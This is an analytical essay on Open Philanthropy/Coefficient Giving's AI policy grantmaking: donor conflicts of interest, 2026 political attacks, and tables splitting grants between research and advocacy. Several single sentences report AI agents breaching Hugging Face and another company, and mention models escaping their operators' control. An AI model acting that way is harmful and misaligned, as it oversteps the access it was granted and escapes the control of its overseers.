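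A more serious version of Bass's worry is that outside evaluators may depend on donors whose wealth depends on the companies under evaluation. TNW made a similar argument in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had breached the software platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. If much of the next decade's safety funding comes from AI shares, a fall in their price would also shrink the budgets of the people who check the companies' work.

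Future donors could create a larger conflict of interest than past investments have. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer put that share at about $37.8 billion at the February valuation, more than five times the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely vehicle for the new giving. Berger answered that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't have the personal stakes in the rivalry with OpenAI that others did. Still, an adviser that hopes to attract Anthropic's founders as donors has a reason not to campaign for a law that would badly hurt their company, even if the adviser and its existing donors own no shares.

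Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. To reduce the conflict, in October 2026 it adopted a standard practice of donating any shares it receives from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that provides mosquito nets. AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep the funder's AI policy work credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds.

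This is an improvement, but a limited one. The commitment covers shares that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments in the future, so it would not by itself dispose of an older holding such as Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has also supported AMF for 15 years and made its largest grant to the charity yet in August 2026. If AMF becomes rich from AI shares, Coefficient Giving could spend more of its own money elsewhere, so it would still have some reason to want those shares to do well. Choosing a charity it had never funded would have reduced this incentive.

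### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Politico's story also raised the fear that fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from problems such as discrimination by automated systems. One issue can crowd out another only if they compete for something scarce, and these two probably don't compete for money. If Open Philanthropy had spent nothing on AI, it would more likely have bought mosquito nets or funded farm animal campaigns than paid for research on biased hiring software.

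Competition for attention is a more plausible concern. If congressional staff have as little time for AI as Green-Lowe estimated, a briefing on human extinction could easily use all of it. The critics can also point to Berger and Oehlsen's view that proposals aimed at smaller harms are often too restrictive. The funder therefore disagrees with some of the laws these critics want, in addition to focusing on other risks.

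Several of the measures Open Philanthropy favours could address present harms as well as catastrophic risks. An independent auditor can check both whether a model discriminates and whether it would help someone make biological weapons. A duty to report incidents could cover wrongful arrests as well as models that escape their operators' control. That depends on how the law defines an incident, and a group that cares only about catastrophe may accept a narrow definition. Researchers could test whether concern about catastrophe crowded out work on present harms by comparing bills and hearings on those harms in offices that had a Horizon fellow with those in similar offices that did not.

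The division between present and future has also become less clear since 2023. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI agents have broken into a real company and that, in a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. It is now harder to argue that only a donor's network cares about the subject, though the poll doesn't show how much that network contributed to the worry.

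### The attacks of 2026

The Trump administration intensified the dispute in September 2026. After several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, President Trump called their fears a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation.

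Later that month a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House had written it. The memo accuses effective altruists of building a pipeline of AI doom and of putting foreigners ahead of citizens and shrimp ahead of families. It calls the family ties between Anthropic and the movement "the Anthropic knot".

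The marriage is real, but it does not show that anyone at Anthropic directs the funder's grants. The funder's interest in shrimp is also real. Berger did not deny the movement's influence on Coefficient Giving or its odder causes, and he told Smith that being weird is a drawback philanthropy should sometimes accept. Coefficient Giving's two AI safety and policy teams accounted for less than a third of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, which fits poorly with the idea that it exists to spread alarm about AI.

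No official inquiry into Coefficient Giving is publicly known, although a congressional committee or an agency could begin one without announcing it. Bass was calling for a congressional investigation in mid-September, which suggests he knew of none already under way. The memo, the posts and the television interviews are political attacks and cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. An inquiry with that power could settle some of the factual questions, such as who owns which shares.

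The administration has its own reasons to resist AI laws. Forlini reported that it feared falling behind China and worried that slower development would hurt a stock market that AI shares had been holding up. These motives don't make the criticism wrong, and some of it comes from the administration's opponents. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Curi and Caputo quoted a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs dangerous.

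The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch effective altruism, answered the administration in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) pointed to $1.4 billion that donors had directed through GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the charge that the movement neglects living people, but it has no bearing on whether a donor with AI investments should be paying for AI policy.

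### Who would gain from strict rules

Sacks had made a more specific charge a year earlier, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2025). The term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, but in this debate it mostly means that a company seeks rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei denied the charge in his statement, pointing out that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and hired policy experts from both parties. That shows the company is not simply partisan, but it is little evidence of who gains from the rules Anthropic supports. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended it as one of the good guys.

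Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the Politico story that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would entrench existing monopolies. On her view, Open Philanthropy was promoting a rule that would protect the rich and reputable companies in its own network. If Moskovitz or Good Ventures owns shares in Anthropic, supporting groups that want to regulate it may therefore not go against their financial interests, and so may not show that they are sincere.

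A law raises a leading company's share price only if the company gains more from the law weakening its competitors than it loses from compliance and from a regulator delaying its products.

Suppose a licence costs a company worth $380 billion about $200 million a year, and investors value that cost at 20 times the annual amount. Then *c* is $4 billion, or about 1% of the company's value. Without delays, the licence benefits shareholders if weaker competition adds more than 1%. If investors also expect delays to take 5%, or $19 billion, off the company's value, weaker competition would have to add more than 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cheap licence with an obliging regulator might suit Anthropic very well, while a strict regulator could do it serious harm.

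We can't tell whether a shareholder's support for regulation shows capture or sincerity until we know which regulation it is. The shareholder's position is most informative on laws that would hurt the leading companies but do little to hold back new ones. A pause in frontier development is the clearest example, because it would stop the leaders from selling better models. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. We would expect a captured funder to refuse, but we would also expect it of a funder that worries about laws that backfire and has an employee, Trevor Levin, who publicly doubts that radical demands help.

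According to Transformer, the organisation was funding AI safety work before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so shares in those companies can't explain why it became interested. The shares could still have affected which laws it came to prefer. But if Bass's figures are right, the Anthropic stake grew about fifteenfold just before Watney took over the US portfolio, and his published examples of good policy leave out the licences that Muehlhauser had proposed in 2023. A funder trying to protect its investment with licences would have moved towards them as the stake grew.

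A subtler version of the objection remains. Watney favours independent auditors, and Anthropic's own policy recommends that major AI companies commission independent reviews of their safety claims. The funder and the company may agree because audits are a good idea, or because Anthropic can easily accept them. It would help to know whether the funder's grantees ask for audits that can block a release, as in CAIP's first bill, or only for audits that produce a report. Successive drafts of bills, and the advice grantees gave on them, would be better evidence than the list of shareholders.

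The size of the holding does matter, though. A 2% rise in shares worth $7.7 billion would be $154 million, slightly more than Muehlhauser's team gave away in 2025. If the shares belong to the foundation, the gain would pay for grants rather than personal spending, but people can also be biased in favour of their own charity's budget. Good Ventures could publish what it owns in AI companies and who decides when to sell.

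Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, changes in their price will provide another test. If investors think a strict law would protect Anthropic from competitors, the shares should rise when the law becomes more likely to pass. If the shares fall, supporters of the law who own them are probably acting against their financial interest. A single rise or fall would be weak evidence, since a bill often gains support because of an alarming accident that hurts AI shares anyway, but a pattern over several bills would be informative.

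### Whether open lobbying is easier to check

Funding a 501(c)(4) that lobbies openly makes a donor's influence easier to check in one respect, though it might seem to make the problem worse because the group's purpose is to change laws. Organisations that lobby Congress beyond a modest amount have to register and report every quarter what they spent and which issues and bills they worked on. A fellow who suggests wording to a senator doesn't have to file an equivalent report, nor does a think tank whose briefings fall outside the legal definition of lobbying.

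| What the donor funds | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow in a congressional office | The sponsor and the placement, if someone publishes them | What the fellow advised or drafted |
| A think tank | Reports, testimony and public events | Private briefings |
| A 501(c)(4) that lobbies | Spending on lobbying, and the issues and bills | Who gave the group its money |

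Even when lobbying is done openly, its funding can be less transparent. A 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public, though election spending has separate disclosure rules. Coefficient Giving's Action Fund partly fills this gap by listing the groups it supports in its tax filings, but these appear long after the money has gone out. Grants from a donor-advised fund are harder to trace because the public filing names the charity that holds the account, not the donor who suggested the gift. The loss of the central grants database has also made funding for think tanks and fellowships harder to trace.

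On balance, a lobbying group is easier to scrutinise than a fellow working in a senator's office, provided the group's funder promptly discloses its support. The senator's staff know that a lobbyist has come to persuade them, whereas a fellow's advice comes to the senator as a colleague's. Opponents can also look up the bill a group is lobbying for and argue against it.

This difference matters for Berger's general defence of philanthropy. He told Smith that philanthropy should pay for things that have a strong ethical case but that fewer than half of voters would support. That is a good defence of funding mosquito nets or research into a danger most people haven't noticed, but a weaker defence of influencing legislation, which people have to obey whether or not they share the donor's ethics. A group that lobbies openly for an AI law still has to persuade a majority of legislators to vote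 for it, over the objections of the companies' lobbyists. A donor who pays for the advice inside a legislator's office has less need to win that argument in public.

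## How much of the money moved to advocacy

Most of the traceable AI policy money still goes to research. Open Philanthropy's larger policy grants from 2018 to 2022 paid for think tanks and training, and it began funding advocates as well in 2023. Of the $37.5 million in larger grants from 2023 to spring 2025, about a sixth went to grants solely for advocacy. That share rises to a third if every grant with a mixed or unclear purpose counts as advocacy. But the public record is incomplete, and Muehlhauser's team gave away over $140 million in 2025, so the true share could be quite different.

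### The larger grants since 2018

The table classifies each grant by the funder's own description of its purpose or, for general support, by the description of the grantee.

- **Research** means studies and advice to officials. It includes think tanks that also train people.
- **Training** means courses, fellowships and career grants.
- **Advocacy** means that the stated purpose is persuasion or a change in policy.
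- **Mixed** means that the description combines advocacy with research or education, or is too short to classify.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | 2 years | Training |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | 5 years | Research |
| 2020 | Wilson Center, two grants | $864,980 | Not stated | Training |
| March 2020 | Individuals' AI policy careers | $593,540 | Not stated | Training |
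| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Not stated | Research |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | 3 years | Research |
| 2022 | Wilson Center | $2 million | 2 years | Training |
| June 2023 | Foundation for American Innovation | $552,500 | Not stated | Mixed |
| 2023 | Federation of American Scientists | $400,000 | Not stated | Advocacy |
| 2023 | IFP Action | $341,660 | Not stated | Mixed |
| January and April 2024 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $3,839,944 | Not stated | Research |
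| July 2024 | Foundation for American Innovation | $423,500 | Not stated | Mixed |
| 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3 million | 2 years | Advocacy |
| Undated | Center for Responsible Innovation | $3 million | 2 years | Mixed |
| 2024 | GovAI | $400,000 | Not stated | Research |
| February 2025 | GovAI, general support | $2,995,207 | Not stated | Research |
| February 2025 | GovAI, field-building | $441,613 | Not stated | Training |
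| Early 2025 | Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | Not stated | Research |
| Early 2025 | Training for Good | $461,069 | Not stated | Training |
| Early 2025 | SeedAI | $1,610,178 | Not stated | Mixed |
| Early 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 | Not stated | Mixed |
| Early 2025 | Global Shield | $2,320,000 | 2 years | Advocacy |
| Early 2025 | Good Ancestors Policy | $580,236 | Not stated | Advocacy |
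| April 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 | 2 years | Research |

Most of the rows for early 2025 come from a list of 25 AI grants that Open Philanthropy published. The list has no award dates. Several titles include "2025" or "February 2025", but the dates of the other grants are approximate. Open Philanthropy's $552,500 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation is a clear case of a mixed grant, since it was for "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) records a second grant, for the same work, as an exit grant, which is a final grant to help a recipient adjust to the end of funding.

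Adding up the rows gives these totals:

| Class | 2018–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $94.4 million (96%) | $24.2 million (64%) |
| Training | $3.9 million (4%) | $0.9 million (2%) |
| Mixed | None | $6.2 million (16%) |
| Advocacy | None | $6.3 million (17%) |
| Total | $98.2 million | $37.5 million |

(The 2023–2025 column includes the undated grant to the Center for Responsible Innovation.)

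The fall from $94.4 million to $24.2 million doesn't show that Open Philanthropy cut research funding. CSET received all but $450,000 of the earlier sum, in two unusually large grants that each covered several years. Without CSET, the early grants in the table are mostly for training. The later column is also much less complete. It omits RAND, which also did AI policy research with Open Philanthropy's money. The percentages are therefore more useful than the totals, though they too depend on which grants are in the table.

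Some of the classifications are debatable. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield* describes advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, and the money came from both the biosecurity and AI budgets. If only half of it counts as AI money, advocacy's share for 2023–2025 falls from 17% to 14%. The table also leaves out grants for studies of AI trends, which inform policy without being about policy. The early 2025 list includes two large ones, $4.1 million for Epoch AI and $3.6 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Adding just these two to the research total would also lower advocacy's share from 17% to 14%.

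The change after 2022 appears under any reasonable classification of the grants, though. None of the main grants before then went to a group whose stated purpose was advocacy, but by spring 2025 at least four such groups had received one.

### Two advocacy groups and one think tank

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) received the largest grant in the table that went purely to advocacy. Open Philanthropy calls it a nonprofit advocacy organisation focused on AI, and recommended $3 million over two years for general support. Its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), received the same amount over the same period. Open Philanthropy describes CRI's work as issue promotion, policy research and development, and education, so its grant is in the mixed class.

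Each group therefore received $1.5 million a year, or $3 million a year between them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that studies AI standards, the governance of computing power and international agreements. According to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025), it received $11,510,081 over two years, or about $5.75 million a year. That is nearly twice as much as the two sister groups received together, and almost four times as much as ARI received alone.

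This supports Green-Lowe's complaint that advocates get much less than researchers, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the funder because the IAPS grant was a renewal. Coefficient Giving typically prefers its first grant to an AI governance project to be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider a larger grant once it has seen results. The grants to ARI and CRI both fit that range, and may have been small because the groups were new to the funder. The size of their renewals will be a better test of its opinion of advocacy.

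Funding for at least one research group, IAPS, grew quickly while the funder was taking on advocates. Good Ventures gave IAPS $3,011,895 in January 2024 and another $828,049 that April. If those two grants had to last until the next one in April 2025, they provided about $3.1 million a year. The 2025 renewal raised this to $5.75 million, an increase of nearly 90%.

### The larger increase in technical safety

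The biggest recent change in overall AI safety funding was the growth in technical grants, which had little to do with policy research or advocacy. According to Coefficient Giving, grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The $111 million increase equals 37 years of funding for ARI and CRI at $3 million a year.

Berger's explanation was that better AI systems had made safety experiments more productive, so the field now lacked money and people rather than promising lines of research. The technical team published a detailed call for proposals and adopted a faster approval process for it. None of this depended on a judgment about advocacy, but it means that a donor who looked only at the growth of the AI budget in 2025 would have seen a funder investing heavily in research.

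It is harder to judge whether technical work grew at the expense of policy. The two teams gave similar amounts in 2025, but their growth cannot be compared without a matching policy total for 2024. Coefficient Giving expected its governance giving to grow in 2026, but Berger wrote that total AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because some teams would spend time helping to create organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028.

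### What the Action Fund paid for

The Good Ventures Foundation can't give unrestricted money to a 501(c)(4), so grants for lobbying should appear in the accounts of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The fund's tax filings are the best record of these grants, but its total spending is a poor measure of AI advocacy. According to ProPublica, the fund spent $77.5 million in 2023 and $58.6 million in 2024. It spent more in 2021, $89.3 million, before Open Philanthropy's main AI grants included any advocates.

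The 2024 figure has caused some confusion, because Grantable, a website that helps charities find funders, puts the Action Fund's annual giving that year at only $16.8 million. That number is the sum of 29 grants to named recipients in the US. Civic Intelligence, a website that reproduces nonprofits' tax filings, gives the full breakdown:

| Spending in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to US organisations | $16.7 million |
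| Grants abroad | $18.8 million |
| Grants to individuals in the US | $1.9 million |
| Fees for administering grants | $11.9 million |
| Fees for project consultants | $8.8 million |
| Taxes, legal costs and other expenses | $0.6 million |
| Total | $58.6 million |

The named grants add up to within $100,000 of the filing's total for US organisations, so almost nothing is missing. Total grants fell by a third from 2023, from $55.9 million to $37.4 million. Grantable's headline figure misleadingly shows giving falling by more than half, though its page gives the full $37.4 million further down.

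Seven of the 29 named grants in 2024 were clearly for work on AI:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2,948,728 | General support |
| GovAI | $400,000 | General support |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $180,000 | Cybersecurity bootcamp |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | $110,000 | AI policy research in the EU and Latin America |
| Future Tech Insights | $100,000 | Public understanding of AI safety |
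| Ashgro | $31,495 | AI safety community-building |
| Virtue AI | $30,000 | Prizes at an AI conference |
| Total | $3,800,223 | |

The ARI payment is almost certainly the $3 million grant described above. The Action Fund uses accrual accounting, which records a multi-year grant when the funder commits to it. If the accountants slightly discounted the second year's payment, that would explain the missing $51,272. The grant therefore dates to 2024 and came from the Action Fund.

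ARI received more than three quarters of the money in the seven named AI grants, which together made up about 6.5% of the Action Fund's total spending. Much larger sums went to causes unrelated to AI. The Action Fund's largest named grantee in 2024, the Accountable Justice Action Fund, received $6.4 million. A trade association for plant-based foods received $2.5 million.

Kindora, another website about funders, lists the Action Fund's 2023 grants (under the year 2024), which show a smaller AI programme. The grants that were clearly for AI included $404,546 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for community-building, $400,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for "policy change", $341,660 to IFP Action for AI policy and $230,000 to Leap Laboratories for safety research, totalling about $1.4 million. These four were among the 21 largest of that year's 38 named grants. The other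 17 totalled only about $1.6 million, so any AI grants among them were probably small.

The Action Fund's spending on AI therefore appears to have grown from 2023 to 2024, while its total spending fell by 24%. Most of the fall came from two grantees outside AI. The Accountable Justice Action Fund received $5.1 million less than the year before, and funding for an anti-malnutrition campaign fell from $7.7 million to $163,083. The fall wasn't caused by a lack of money, since the Action Fund received $79.3 million in publicly traded shares in 2024 and ended the year with $24.5 million more than it started with.

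The filings don't include a complete figure for AI. About $14.8 million of grantmaking in 2024 took place in Europe, and the regional totals don't separate AI from other causes. Some of the $8.8 million for consultants could have been for AI. The Action Fund reported another $1.2 million of election spending, which may have been unrelated to AI.

Not every Action Fund grant is for lobbying. The fund describes its work as covering research, public education, advocacy and lobbying, and it has made a grant to GovAI, a research centre. The total of its AI grants would therefore overstate its funding for lobbying.

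### What the public record leaves out

The early 2025 rows and the April grant to IAPS add up to $25.6 million, about 18% of what Muehlhauser's team gave away that year. Some of the remaining grants are public elsewhere, but the funder doesn't publish every grant. Politically sensitive grants are probably more likely to stay private, in which case the public record understates advocacy funding.

The grant records also leave out money from other donors. During its open call for AI governance, Coefficient Giving could pass a strong application to any of more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures. If one of them then funded an advocacy group directly on its advice, the grant would not appear in the records of Good Ventures or the Action Fund. Such donors could be especially useful for work that Good Ventures has decided not to fund.

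Splitting a grant between payers can also hide part of it. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2,320,000 to Global Shield, but Good Ventures lists only one, for $2,170,000. The other must account for the remaining $150,000, and anyone working only from Good Ventures' records would miss it. It is just as easy to count the same money twice. GovAI received at least three grants in the autumn of 2024. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*, which reproduces grant records, lists one of them as $600,000 over three years, and the Action Fund reported $400,000 for GovAI that year. It is unclear whether these amounts overlap, so the table above includes only the amount in the tax filing.

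Money for AI work can also be recorded under another budget category. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress* lists three grants in 2023 totalling $9,341,660 over three years, all under innovation policy. In the same year, the Action Fund gave IFP Action, the think tank's political arm, $1,200,000 for work on various policies and $341,660 for AI policy. Subtracting these two payments from the total leaves $7,800,000, a round number that suggests they are two of the three grants. If so, a search of the AI budget would miss the $341,660 explicitly for AI policy, as well as whatever the think tank spent on AI from the other two grants.

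General support creates a different problem because the recipient decides how to divide it between research and advocacy. Take a charity that spends $5.75 million a year, the amount IAPS receives from this grant. Under the numerical limits in section 501(h), it could spend about $438,000 on lobbying ($225,000 for the first $1.5 million of its spending, plus 5% of the remaining $4.25 million). That is nearly 30% of ARI's yearly $1.5 million. A think tank in the research class could therefore lobby a good deal and still be overwhelmingly a research organisation, and ARI can spend its grant on policy analysis.

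Tax filings will eventually fill some of these gaps, but the Action Fund's treasurer didn't sign the 2024 return until mid-November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended.

### The range of plausible shares

Open Philanthropy's published advocacy grants from early 2025, to Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy, total $2.9 million, or 2% of the team's $140 million. The true share is almost certainly higher, because 2% would be right only if Open Philanthropy published every advocacy grant it made and kept only research grants private.

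If the missing grants resembled the visible ones, advocacy would account for 11% of the 2025 money, or 19% with the mixed grants included. That is roughly $16 million to $26 million, or about 5% to 9% of both AI teams' combined giving. The former CAIP researcher estimated that direct advocacy received 1% to 15% of the money from all AI safety funders. The two ranges are consistent, but this is weak support for either one, because the visible grants aren't a random sample and a single large grant could change the result.

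Advocacy probably did not take most of the 2025 budget. The table identifies about $20.8 million of research and training grants that year, so advocacy and mixed grants could in principle have taken the other 85%. But the year's open call for proposals listed six areas, including policy development, law and technical governance, and advocacy was not among them. For campaigns to have taken most of the money, the unpublished grants would have to be completely different from both the published ones and the work described in the call.

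Research funding probably did not shrink either. The research and training grants in the table average $19.6 million a year from 2018 to 2022. The 2025 figure is slightly higher, at $20.8 million, even though it comes from less than a fifth of the team's giving. Both figures omit some grants, but the 2025 figure omits far more. Research and training could have fallen only if nearly all of the missing $114 million went to something else.

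The research budget grew, but it could have grown more without the advocacy grants. The Action Fund paid for ARI from an account that also supports campaigns on criminal justice, food and housing. If ARI had received nothing, some of its $3 million might have gone to AI research, but much of it could as easily have gone to one of those campaigns.

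## What the funder still declined to support

Open Philanthropy declined most of the funding opportunities it saw in every field, including some campaigns for AI laws. Refusals are harder to study than grants because nearly all happen before any formal decision and few are documented. A group may lack a grant because of a stated rule, a donor's preference or a poor opinion of its work, or because it never applied.

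| What went unfunded | Kind of refusal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) groups that miss an "especially high bar" | Stated policy | The funder's email to CAIP |
| CAIP | Judgment of one applicant | The same email |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Donor's preference, looser since October 2025 | Statements by the funder's staff |
| Foundation for American Innovation after 2024 | Stated exit, reason unknown | The grant page |
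| New organisations with broad aims | Stated policy, for one call | The call for proposals |
| Advocacy as a subject of that call | Inference from silence | The call for proposals |
| Center for AI Safety after 2023 | Inference from silence | Grant records |
| Campaigns to pause AI | One group's accusation, otherwise silence | Posts by campaigners |
| AI election spending in 2026 | Inference from silence | Federal filings and press reports |

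### Conservative groups

In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and to stop entering new causes by default. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees who lost support. In the forum discussion that followed, Moskovitz explained that every cause took energy as well as money, and that he found it harder to give his energy to causes where he lacked conviction. He was already anxious about retribution for the couple's work in national politics. He also preferred not to explain specific decisions, because he expected critics to use the details against him.

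The limit on conservative AI policy work became public five months later. Muehlhauser, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, was trying to correct misconceptions about his team's grants. He thought AI policy work that engaged conservative audiences was especially urgent and neglected, and he said his team regularly recommended right-of-centre opportunities to several funders. When a reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures as one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. The limit was the donor's preference, and Open Philanthropy's staff wanted somebody to fund the work.

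Muehlhauser did not think the limit mattered much in practice. His team had searched for right-of-centre groups for years and found only a few that seemed good enough. He said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for more such groups.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He was not a neutral observer, because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for several of Lightcone's programmes. *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies* includes part of the exchange. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. As Muehlhauser had said, the other donors declined most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended to them. Habryka concluded that Good Ventures' limits greatly reduced the money for conservative groups and discouraged people from starting them.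 Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team.

Habryka's 95% figure covered the whole organisation, including malaria nets and chicken welfare. He started from about $600 million a year in grants from Good Ventures, which at 95% of the total would leave about $32 million from other donors. That is small for the whole organisation but would be large in AI policy, where Muehlhauser's team gave away a little over $140 million in 2025. Habryka admitted that he knew much less about AI governance and could imagine Good Ventures' share there being substantially lower. By 2025 the figure was out of date even for the whole organisation, since other donors provided about a fifth of the money.

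His point about incentives still holds despite the correction. Someone thinking of leaving a job to start a conservative AI policy group has to consider who will fund it in its fifth year as well as its first. If the field's largest donor has ruled out part of that work without defining which part, a sensible founder may do something else. Muehlhauser's team would then find few good groups to recommend, which is the shortage he described. We can't tell from years of unsuccessful searching whether the donor's limits caused the shortage or it would have existed anyway.

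Muehlhauser's better reply was that Good Ventures directly funded plenty of work that engaged Republicans, including Horizon's fellows. So the limit seems to have affected some conservative advocates without stopping grantees from talking to conservatives.

Good Ventures paid for two grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank in Washington, which contradicts a stronger version of the complaint. The forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* reposts a comment in which Habryka wrote that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. He warned readers that he was speculating.

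The second of those grants, for $423,500, was the exit grant of July 2024. Open Philanthropy described it as operational support and gave no reason for the exit. The donor's preference is a plausible explanation, since Good Ventures had announced a month earlier that it was narrowing its giving, but funders also leave when a project has finished or disappointed them. The think tank may also have found other funding with Open Philanthropy's help. Muehlhauser said that his colleagues had moved tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the previous year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently left.

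On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. It did not expect this to change much, since it was already working with more donors who could pay for such grants. Habryka was probably right about the incentives if many more good conservative proposals have arrived since then. If few have, Muehlhauser's explanation looks better, although founders may take years to trust a donor that has changed its mind before.

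### What the limits cost

The day after that announcement, Open Philanthropy published an article, now on Coefficient Giving's site, telling other philanthropists that it could typically find them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety funding of Good Ventures, its main donor. "Marginal" here means the next grant Good Ventures would make if it had a little more to spend. By this estimate, $1 million from a new donor does as much good as another $2 million to $5 million from Good Ventures.

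Good Ventures wouldn't necessarily get the same return by dropping its limits. Some of the extra value depends on whose money it is, since a conservative group might lose credibility by taking money from Moskovitz, who is active in the Democratic Party. Other grants offer a higher return simply because Good Ventures chose not to make them, and those choices do lower its own return. The article, an appeal for donors, didn't separate these two sources of value or show how staff had calculated the multiple.

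The claim is also hard to reconcile with what Muehlhauser had said a year earlier. If good opportunities were scarce and money was plentiful, grants worth several times the marginal one shouldn't have gone unfunded. Conservative groups may have been scarce while other parts of AI safety had plenty of good projects, or the field may have changed in the meantime. But a conservative group that heard in 2024 that money was not the problem had some reason to be surprised by the 2025 article.

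### The open call for proposals

Someone looking for a written rule against advocacy would probably start with Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026. There is no such rule in it. The call had six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as security standards and ways to test models;
- policy development;
- policies for the leading AI companies;
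- international governance;
- law;
- strategic analysis of the risks.

For the first five areas, the call asked applicants to develop and vet proposals, mechanisms or legal frameworks. The sixth was for research on how dangerous AI might arise and how soon. The list did not include campaigns, but the call explicitly excluded only work with little relevance to catastrophic risks and proposals that suited another of the funder's programmes. An exceptional proposal outside the six areas could still succeed. An established advocacy group could also ask for general support, though the standard for that was higher.

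Advocates also had other routes to a grant. Coefficient Giving told existing grantees in the call to contact the person who managed their last grant, so a group like ARI would not have needed the call for a renewal. ARI's first grant came from the Action Fund, which can pay for lobbying, but the call named Good Ventures, a private foundation, as a possible payer. Private foundations can't earmark money for lobbying, so inviting lobbying plans from the public would have been awkward even for a funder that liked them. The call is therefore weak evidence that Coefficient Giving was refusing to fund advocacy.

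This did make advocacy funding harder for newcomers to get. A researcher without contacts could fill in a form in an hour and usually get an answer within a week, while a campaigner in the same position had no such invitation to apply and would have needed the funder to count lobbying as "exceptional".

In the call, the funder also generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad objectives, because it thought a new group should begin with a focused mission and expand gradually. This would have counted equally against a start-up like CAIP and a new think tank with a long research agenda.

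By September 2026 the funder was much keener on new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes helping to create missing organisations as part of the staff's job. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, the funder approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

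Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, seeks people to create "research, technologies, and institutions". Its examples from other industries include accident investigators and independent auditors. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, but an advocacy group could easily meet that requirement. Lobbying is missing from this description too, but Muehlhauser had begun looking for founders of advocacy groups in late 2025, which suggests that such omissions prove little.

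Muehlhauser's November 2024 forum post is better evidence of a general preference. He wrote that most of the funding had gone to developing talent and producing knowledge, and less to advocacy for specific interventions. He also wrote that the leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, and that grantees regularly advocated policies that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. So the funder gave advocacy a lower priority than research but had no rule against it.

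### The Center for AI Safety and campaigns for a pause

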